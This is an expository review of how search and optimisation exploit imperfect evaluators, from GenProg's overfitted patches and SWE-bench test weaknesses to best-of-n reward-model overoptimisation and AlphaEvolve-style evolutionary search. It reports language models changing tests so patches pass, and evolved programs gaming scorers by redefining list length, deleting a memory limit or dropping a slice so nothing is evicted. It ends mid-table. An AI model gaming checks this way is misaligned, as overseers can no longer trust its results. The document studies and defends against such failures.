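GenProg's developers have argued that researchers now judge patches too strictly. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the common practice of comparing each patch with the one written by the software's own developer. A bug can have any number of valid fixes, and experienced developers fix the same bug in different ways.

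One example is a bug that let attackers disable openldap, a directory server. The bug was in a loop that checked requests with very large tags, the numbers that identify the type of request. The developers removed some faulty checks from the loop, while GenProg removed the loop itself, which left the server unable to handle tags above 127. But openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two patches behave identically in practice.

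In Le Goues and colleagues' other example, GenProg automatically repaired a web server after an attack. Its patch closed a security hole in a PHP function that replaces text, but it also stopped the function from replacing single characters. When they tested the patch with 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. Losing a rarely used feature may be a good trade if the security hole is severe and no one is available to write a proper fix.

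This argument applies well to Martinez and colleagues, who required a correct patch to be equivalent to the developer's. It is a weaker defense of GenProg's original results, because Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed a fault in each patch they called incorrect, and for 37 of the 55 defects the patches failed on the original test inputs. The web server example does show that an incorrect patch can still be useful, depending on who uses the program and for what.

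Even a wrong patch may help a developer who treats it as a suggestion. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved developers' chances of fixing a bug. Overfitted suggestions reduced those chances, but by a smaller amount.

### Wrong patches from language models

Current repair systems use language models, which can write new code instead of rearranging old statements. Researchers often compare these systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. The system receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and the benchmark then runs hidden tests on its patch, many taken from the developer's own fix.

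In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, from the 30 highest-ranked systems at the end of 2025. They then strengthened the tests in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for relevant code that the old tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 per cent. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. In one task, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

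The new tests were sometimes too strict, a fault GenProg's developers had warned about. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required some peculiarity of the developer's patch, and Yu and colleagues corrected them before calculating these results. Even without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests rejected 1,683 patches. Wu and colleagues caution that the count depends on the revised tests being correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the benchmarks' original tests can also be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change.

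METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers can reject code that works, though, and the AI systems had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor would.

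Some of the mistakes language models make resemble GenProg's. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a bug for which a developer broadened the condition protecting a piece of code, while a language model removed the condition. In another case, a model's patch passed all the tests by adding a special case for empty data, without fixing the underlying method. Faulty test harnesses also remain a problem. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the code that reads the test results changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

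None of these figures measures how much a search distorts its objective, because the systems could not see the benchmark's tests and so could not use them to select patches. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues came closer in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025). They had a language model write its own test for each of 449 problems and used that test as the score. If a patch failed, the model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The benchmark's hidden tests served as the independent measure.

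| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the model's own test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

With Claude, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the model's own test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had already passed the hidden tests before revision, and two revisions broke patches that had been correct. The net gain was therefore five solved problems, less than a quarter of the gain on the model's own test. The search still served the objective, since both measures improved. In 4 of the 22 cases, the model got its patch to pass partly or wholly by changing the test.

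In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues told the model only whether its patch had passed, without showing it the test. Fewer patches then passed, and more than half of the newly passing ones still failed the hidden tests. They also gave the models the hidden tests for the bug itself. Of the patches that passed these, 5.8 per cent of Claude's and 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones, so current rates may be lower.

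## Choosing the best of many answers from a language model

A language model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same question. A simple way to search with one is therefore to ask repeatedly and keep the best answer, a method known as best-of-n:

1. Draw n answers independently from the model.
2. Score each answer with an evaluator, such as a reward model or a set of unit tests.
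3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The search budget is n. The interface is narrow because the search can use the evaluator's scores but cannot change how they are computed. With a perfect evaluator, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, drawing more answers can only help. A model that proves a theorem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Most evaluators are imperfect, so the effect of a larger n depends on which mistakes they make.

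### How far best-of-n moves the output

Selection makes high-scoring answers more common than they were in the model's ordinary output. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. For best-of-n, using natural logarithms:

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, we rank each possible answer by the share u of the model's output that scores lower. The chance that all n answers rank below u is uⁿ, so the best answer's rank has a density of nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer of rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that the search returns. The average of log u for these answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

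The formula is exact if no two answers tie. But a language model can give the same answer twice, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero no matter how many answers the search samples.

The bound is 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. If there are no ties, selection makes a typical returned answer about 4 times as probable as before when n = 10, and about 370 times as probable when n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 to the bound, so optimising harder with best-of-n soon takes a lot of compute.

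### Reward-model overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as n grows when the evaluator is a learned reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate its preferences, and then searched for answers that the proxies scored highly. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect they called overoptimization.

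For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because the divergence grows slowly with n, it can take far more answers to lose the gain than to reach its peak. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, by this formula it returns to its starting level only at about n = 5 million.

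Larger language models gained less from this optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must also depend on how many human comparisons the proxy was trained on.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a more general account. They consider any selection method with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence when increased. Reward hacking occurs if increasing the setting past some value lowers the true reward while still raising the proxy score. They call this value, where the true reward peaks, the hacking threshold.

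Their toy example has an exact solution. The proxy score is simply the rank u, and the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. The best answers are therefore at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy's ranking, and answers above that get rapidly worse. The average true reward under best-of-n is proportional to n / [(n + 12)(n + 13)]:

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
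|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

The true reward peaks at 0.68, when the search chooses among 12 or 13 answers. With more than 156, the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked without any search. In the terms of the first section, the search inherits the objective up to about 12 answers and distorts it beyond that.

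Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as the setting increases or has exactly one turning point. It makes three main assumptions:

- A higher setting always shifts probability from lower-ranked answers towards higher-ranked ones.
- When the setting rises slightly, the proportional change in an answer's probability increases with its rank.
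- The true reward has upper and lower limits.

Best-of-n satisfies the first two, since its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The theorem allows four regimes:

| Regime | True reward at first | True reward later |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

However, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 and for those above 0.99, and 0 for all others. With n answers, the average true reward is 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It rises from 0.41 with one answer to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25, and rises again to 0.99 with 500. This example meets all the theorem's assumptions but has two turning points. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

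For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank increases. This condition covers the common worry that a reward model is useful for most answers but wrong about the ones it ranks highest, but not the case where a reward model overrates polished mistakes and still ranks excellent answers above them.

Khalaf and colleagues predict the regime from how the true reward changes at the very bottom and the very top of the ranking. For smooth rewards, the top determines what happens when n is very large, but the start of the curve depends on the whole ranking, not just the bottom. In their own toy example, the true reward is flat at the bottom, yet the average rises at first. Going from one answer to two raises the average true reward exactly when true reward and proxy rank are positively correlated, so a trial with two answers can't isolate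 errors at the top of the ranking.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold in a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and then, for best-of-n, finds the value of n that satisfies:

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r(u) is the true reward at rank u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The middle factor is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. With n = 10, the boundary is at the 90th percentile, so drawing slightly more answers makes those above it more common and those below it less common. The equation holds at the n where the resulting gains and losses in true reward cancel out, which is n = 12.5 in the toy example.

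HedgeTune can also tune two gentler methods. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). A large λ makes this almost the same as ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This closely approximates the distribution with the highest expected proxy score for a given KL divergence.

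Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated one model's scores as the true reward and created a proxy that agreed with those scores except at the top, where it ranked better summaries lower. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10 per cent better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

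They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. In half the training sets, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each small reward model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best policy was not to search. In others, it fell or stayed level over a long range and then rose. When hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level.

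The main difficulty is that HedgeTune needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them once, from an evaluator that is too expensive for everyday use. But the resulting threshold is an average over the questions in the sample and may be wrong for other kinds of question. HedgeTune also stops at a point where the curve is level. In the example with two turning points, it could therefore choose three answers even though 500 would give a much better result.

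*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only modest benefits from hedging in robot-control models that chose among 75 candidates. No single setting of soft best-of-n was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety-constraint violations. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking, but says it may be too conservative in practice.

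### High scores among right and wrong answers

For questions with a definite answer, the direction of the curve depends on a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for scores that follow normal distributions. Correct answers have a mean score of μ_c and a standard deviation of σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at roughly:

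n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Suppose the reward model scores correct answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about 7 answers. If they differ by 0.25, this takes about 3,000. A small change in the reward model can therefore determine whether a system ever generates enough answers to have this problem.

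Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that leads to hacking.

Their remedy does not require true scores. After drawing at least 32 answers, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops drawing once n passes the estimated n*. With the reward model that was hacked most often, this saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where hacking occurred, but it did not improve accuracy on the others. The method assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which is least certain when the reward model is bad.

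### The ceiling with unit tests

Unit tests accept or reject a program instead of ranking it, so a system can keep generating programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that wrong programs that pass the tests limit this method.

Suppose each program is correct with probability p, in which case it passes, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability f. The tests reject the rest, with probability 1 − p − f. The first program to pass is correct with probability:

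p + (1 − p − f)p + (1 − p − f)²p + … = p / (p + f)

If each draw has a 30 per cent chance of being correct (p = 0.3) and a 10 per cent chance of being wrong but passing the tests (f = 0.1), a passing program is correct 75 per cent of the time. After one draw, the system has accepted a correct program 30 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. With up to five draws, the figures are 69 and 23 per cent, and with unlimited draws, 75 and 25 per cent. More draws make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. The same limit applied to GenProg when its search space held many wrong patches for each correct one.

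Over many tasks of varying difficulty, passing programs actually become less trustworthy as n grows. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. It writes a correct program 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the total, and 13 per cent of the time on hard ones. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. From these figures, one can calculate what each further draw adds, as a share of all tasks:

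| Draw | Newly solved correctly | Newly given a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All later draws | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The first draws solve most of the easy tasks. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is usually wrong. With unlimited draws, accuracy would rise from 56 to 72 per cent, but the other 28 per cent of tasks would end with a faulty program that had passed its tests. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two draws. If it does ten times as much harm, the system should not use the model at all.

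Stroebl and colleagues looked for this pattern in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used each benchmark's original tests to select programs, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as an independent measure. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also rounded each number down to an integer, but passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

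Weaker models wrote more of these wrong but passing programs, even as a share of the programs that passed. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, no matter how many programs they generated. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. Passing but wrong programs also tended to be less readable, for example because they ignored instructions about naming variables.

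The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this part of the analysis, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. The ceiling therefore depends on both the model and the tests, and better tests raise it. The formula applies to any accept-or-reject evaluator with a fixed error rate. Stroebl and colleagues warn that such errors also contaminate training data when developers use tests to filter it.

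### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Drawing fewer answers can at best keep a system at the point where answer quality peaks. Raising that peak requires a better way to score answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers unlike those the language model normally produces, because they expect a reward model to be least reliable on such answers. Taking the lowest of ten value estimates served a similar purpose in the robot planner.

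To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. Its predictions are usually close for familiar answers and worse for strange ones, so the new score is:

reward − λ × (prediction error)²

They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

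| Score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and removed most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so unreliable that using it to select from 512 answers brought accuracy close to zero.

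Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 answers to one question was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Familiarity is also a poor guide when the model's usual answer is wrong, because a rare correct answer may then look unfamiliar.

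### A second search that writes tests

For programs, a system can improve the evaluator directly by writing more tests. In *AdverMCTS* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues run two tree searches against each other, both driven by the same language model:

1. The solver searches through possible steps of reasoning and writes programs. Those that pass the public tests, of which there are at most five, enter a shared pool.
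2. The attacker reads the pool and searches for inputs on which its programs give different outputs.
3. The language model reads the problem and decides which output is correct, or discards the input as invalid.
4. The new test joins the test suite. The solver's search lowers the value of the reasoning behind programs that fail it, and later programs must pass it to enter the pool.
5. At the end, the system ranks all the programs by the public tests and breaks ties with the generated ones.

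They measured the results with hidden tests on two sets of 300 competition problems, APPS and TACO. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the language model, the share of problems solved was:

| Method | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 25.7% | 21.0% |
| Best of 16 | 36.3% | 24.3% |
| Tree search with public tests only | 43.4% | 31.0% |
| AdverMCTS | 49.7% | 38.0% |

AdverMCTS with 16 rounds of search also beat the ordinary tree search with 32 rounds, while generating less text. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, AdverMCTS solved 73.3 per cent of the APPS problems, compared with 36.0 per cent for single programs, according to Li and colleagues' conference presentation.

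The generated tests raise the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described. Among programs that had passed the public tests, the generated tests exposed 165 of the 291 wrong ones but also penalised 16.1 per cent of the correct ones. Li and colleagues' figures imply that there were about 273 correct programs, so 48 per cent of the programs that passed the public tests were correct. Rejecting every program that failed a generated test would raise this share to about 65 per cent.

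The results depend heavily on the third step, deciding the correct output. When Li and colleagues let the programs in the pool vote on it, only 38 per cent of the resulting TACO tests were valid, compared with 80 per cent when the language model decided. The share of APPS problems solved fell to 43.7 per cent, about the same as with no attacker. The programs often agreed on a wrong output. Shared mistakes also limit the attacker, because if every program in the pool makes the same mistake, no input produces a disagreement and the attacker cannot create a test.

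## Programs evolved by language models

An evolutionary search builds new candidates from its best earlier ones, whereas best-of-n draws every answer independently. GenProg did this with random edits to C programs. In newer systems, a language model makes the edits. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it, and ShinkaEvolve and GEPA are similar open-source systems.

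### The AlphaEvolve loop

The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns its score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the search that follows:

1. Choose some of the higher-scoring programs as parents.
2. Send them to a language model, which writes changed versions.
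3. Run each new program and compute its score.
4. Add the high scorers to the population, where they can become parents in turn.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model.

For mathematical problems, the evolved program is usually a search routine itself. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects.

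The search component here is the whole loop, the evaluator is the user's function, and the search budget is the number of programs generated. The evaluator has to run code that the search component generated, so the interface includes everything the code can access while it runs.

### Mathematical results with exact checks

Anyone can check some of AlphaEvolve's results without trusting the program that found them. One such result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. An arrangement is valid if every outer centre is exactly 2 units from the central one and no two outer centres are less than 2 units apart. If the coordinates can be scaled to whole numbers, a computer can check these distances without rounding errors. A valid arrangement proves that the kissing number is at least the number of outer spheres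 it contains.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists among AlphaEvolve's results a better lower bound for a kissing number and better algorithms for multiplying matrices, which can be checked by algebra. More search can only help when the checks are exact, as they are here and with a proof checker in best-of-n.

Some problems come in infinitely many sizes, and an evaluator can test a program on only some of them. One example is the finite-field Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and a second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it works and derived a formula for its size. A third, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

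Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most, beat it on several, and fell short on some. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. They found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to a program raise its score a little, and that it sometimes does poorly otherwise. GenProg's tests posed the same difficulty because they gave no credit for a partial fix.

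### How one exploit takes over a population

In best-of-n, an exploit can be selected as the final answer, but it has no effect on the other answers. An evolutionary search also generates new programs from the exploits it selects.

An exploit can spread quickly under the settings used in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026). The paper follows OpenEvolve's standard settings, which divide the population into five "islands" of up to five programs. For 70 per cent of new programs, the search picks the parent from the top fifth of an island, which on a full island is only the best program. If that program contains an exploit, it is the parent of most new programs on its island, and they can easily inherit the exploit. After every 50 programs, the search also copies top programs to neighbouring islands.

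In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an exploit had taken over a population of programs. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible, but the evaluator didn't check that the schedule contained all of them, and the winning program scheduled only three.

In only 3 of the 120 runs on this task was the highest-scoring program one like this. Each run generated 200 programs, so the exploit apparently arose independently about once in 8,000 programs. Yet in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, more than a third of the run's 200 programs.

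One precaution is to keep incorrect programs out of the population, however well they score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes such a rule for evolving code that computes on encrypted data using Google's AI chips. ShinkaEvolve has a similar rule, but OpenEvolve does not. The rule helps only if the correctness test covers everything that matters.

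### A false length and a missing memory limit

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but one mathematician reported that it had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

This is possible because Python, the language of these programs, finds a list's length by running code that belongs to the list. A program can define its own type of list in which this code returns any number. If the score is the number of points in an arrangement, and the evaluator uses the list's length to count them, the program could return three points in a list with a reported length of 1,000.

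The candidate in this case changed how it was scored without changing the text of the evaluation function. An evaluator can block this by copying the output into an ordinary list before measuring it. The evidence is one user's recollection, with no code or score.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report another exploit in *Let the Barbarians In*, which applies evolutionary search to ten problems in computer systems. In one, called Prism, a program must assign language models to GPUs, the processors that run them, without exceeding each GPU's memory. OpenEvolve could rewrite the whole file, including the variable that held the memory limit.

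One program deleted this variable. When the code later tried to use the limit, Python raised an exception, an error signal that normally stops a program. The program caught the exception and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. Here too, the candidate changed how it was scored, because the constraint was in a file it could edit. Cheng and colleagues describe this as an example and do not report the inflated score or how often this happened.

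### Two failures in a cache-eviction study

The best-documented exploits are in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores data about every token in a memory called the KV cache. Deleting the less useful entries saves memory but usually lowers accuracy. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which entries to keep. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find information in long prompts.

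Each program ranked the entries and then selected the best k with this line:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The first part reorders all the entries so that the best k come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. In two of four runs, the language model dropped the `[-k:]`. The function then returned every entry, so nothing was deleted. The evaluator never checked how many entries remained.

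Both runs reported a score of 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 of a model with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and tested the programs again:

| Rule | Reported score | Score when it really deletes 88% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| First affected run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Second affected run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV, an existing rule | – | 69.2 |
| FRC, the rule they recommend | – | 84.6 |

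These programs changed only code they were allowed to change, and the evaluator measured their accuracy correctly. The score was wrong because it left out the memory saving, which was the purpose of the exercise. The exploit also removed any pressure to rank entries well, since ranking has no effect when every entry stays. This may be why the second program did so badly after the repair.

For a later run of 1,500 steps, Poudel and colleagues intended the language model to edit only the formula that ranks the entries. Comments in the file marked the start and end of the editable part. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention these markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them.

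By step 1,073, the run had found a genuine rule that scored 90.7 when deleting 83 per cent of the cache, close to FRC's 91.2. At step 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 took the lead. It had removed the same `[-k:]`, this time from the selection code, which was supposed to be locked. That code carried out the deletion the test depended on, so the program had changed how it was scored. The search then discarded the genuine rule, which Poudel and colleagues recovered from the records.

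Leaving out `[-k:]` is an easy mistake for a programmer to make, and selection kept it because programs containing it scored well. The language model didn't need to understand the evaluator to produce these exploits, just as GenProg's random edits could break the scripts that tested them.

People contributed most of the successful rule. Poudel and colleagues chose the three signals that FRC combines, and their starting version already scored about 91.2. Evolution adjusted the weights, which raised the score by about 0.2. None of the four runs that began with an older set of signals produced FRC's three signals, even though the researchers varied the population size and the randomness of the language model.

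### Incomplete evaluators

Many exploits violate a requirement that the evaluator's author took for granted. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a program must quickly divide a language model's many subnetworks, called experts, among several GPUs so that each GPU has a similar amount of work. One program balanced the load by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. It had not interfered with the evaluator, but the evaluator scored it incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

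The same task also produced one of their best results. The open-source program they started from took 693 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, and an unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.5. In a search that cost less than $15, ShinkaEvolve found a program that takes 1.51 milliseconds and balances the load equally well. It replaces a slow loop with operations on whole arrays and assigns the experts to GPUs in a zigzag pattern.

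Oved and colleagues checked how often such gaps determine the outcome. They examined the best program from each run on five tasks, three of them from Cheng and colleagues. When they could not tell from the logs whether a program had completed the whole task, they ran it again.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
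| Serving language models | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The false prices were possible because the simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program had submitted. In the other faulty cases, the evaluator did not check that the program had done the whole job. The two mathematical tasks had no exploits, and their evaluators check the submitted object directly.

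A few exploits can change a study's conclusion. Before the audit, the best program from one evolutionary method appeared to schedule transactions 5.06 times as well as the best from independent sampling, but afterwards the ratio was 1.02. Cheng and colleagues published average scores of about 3,600 to 4,240 for this task. The exploit probably did not affect those results, because it scored 21,277, while the best valid programs in the audit scored about 4,400.

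The audit also weakens the case for evolution over best-of-n. Generating a program by evolution takes about six times as many tokens as drawing an independent sample, because the prompt includes earlier programs. When Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed the exploits, evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23 to 28 per cent. The problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

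These results are for GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on the three computer-systems tasks was 30 per cent, and the audit found no transaction exploits. Both the value of evolution and the risk of exploits therefore depend on the language model as well as the task.

### Restricting what the search can edit

Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. When the task was to send data between clouds, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path. A full rewrite let it leave out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90 per cent. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. This advice is based on experience, as they report no exploit rates for the two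 approaches.

The cache-eviction study suggests that the size of an edit matters less than its location. The program at step 1,264 came from a system that made small edits, and it needed to remove only a few characters. Small edits offer protection if the software rejects changes outside the permitted part of the file. Poudel and colleagues recommend enforcing this boundary in the software and stating it in the prompt. They now reject any program that returns the wrong number of entries, rather than giving it a low score.

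### Reviewing the evaluator before a run

AlphaEvolve's developers tried to prevent exploits with a critique agent, a language model that reads the problem description and evaluation function before a run and looks for known weaknesses. Bäuerle and colleagues write that it was effective at finding common ones, and the mathematicians found it helpful. But exploits still often appeared during the runs. Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how often exploits occurred with and without the agent, and they acknowledge that evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited.

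The mathematicians mostly describe repeatedly repairing the evaluator. One said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", and another that apparent progress often turned out to be cheating. They typically ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the best objects, corrected the evaluator and started again. Few of them read the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. Georgiev and colleagues also consider the choice of evaluator critical to AlphaEvolve's performance.

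### A second agent that inspects programs

Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, checks programs for exploits during the evolutionary search. A coding agent reads files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes before submitting a program. A second agent then reads the program and checks whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents of later programs.

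The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The inspector was always the weaker of the two models in the table, and the figures are averages of two runs:

| Model writing the programs | Can consult past results | Programs | Flagged as exploits |
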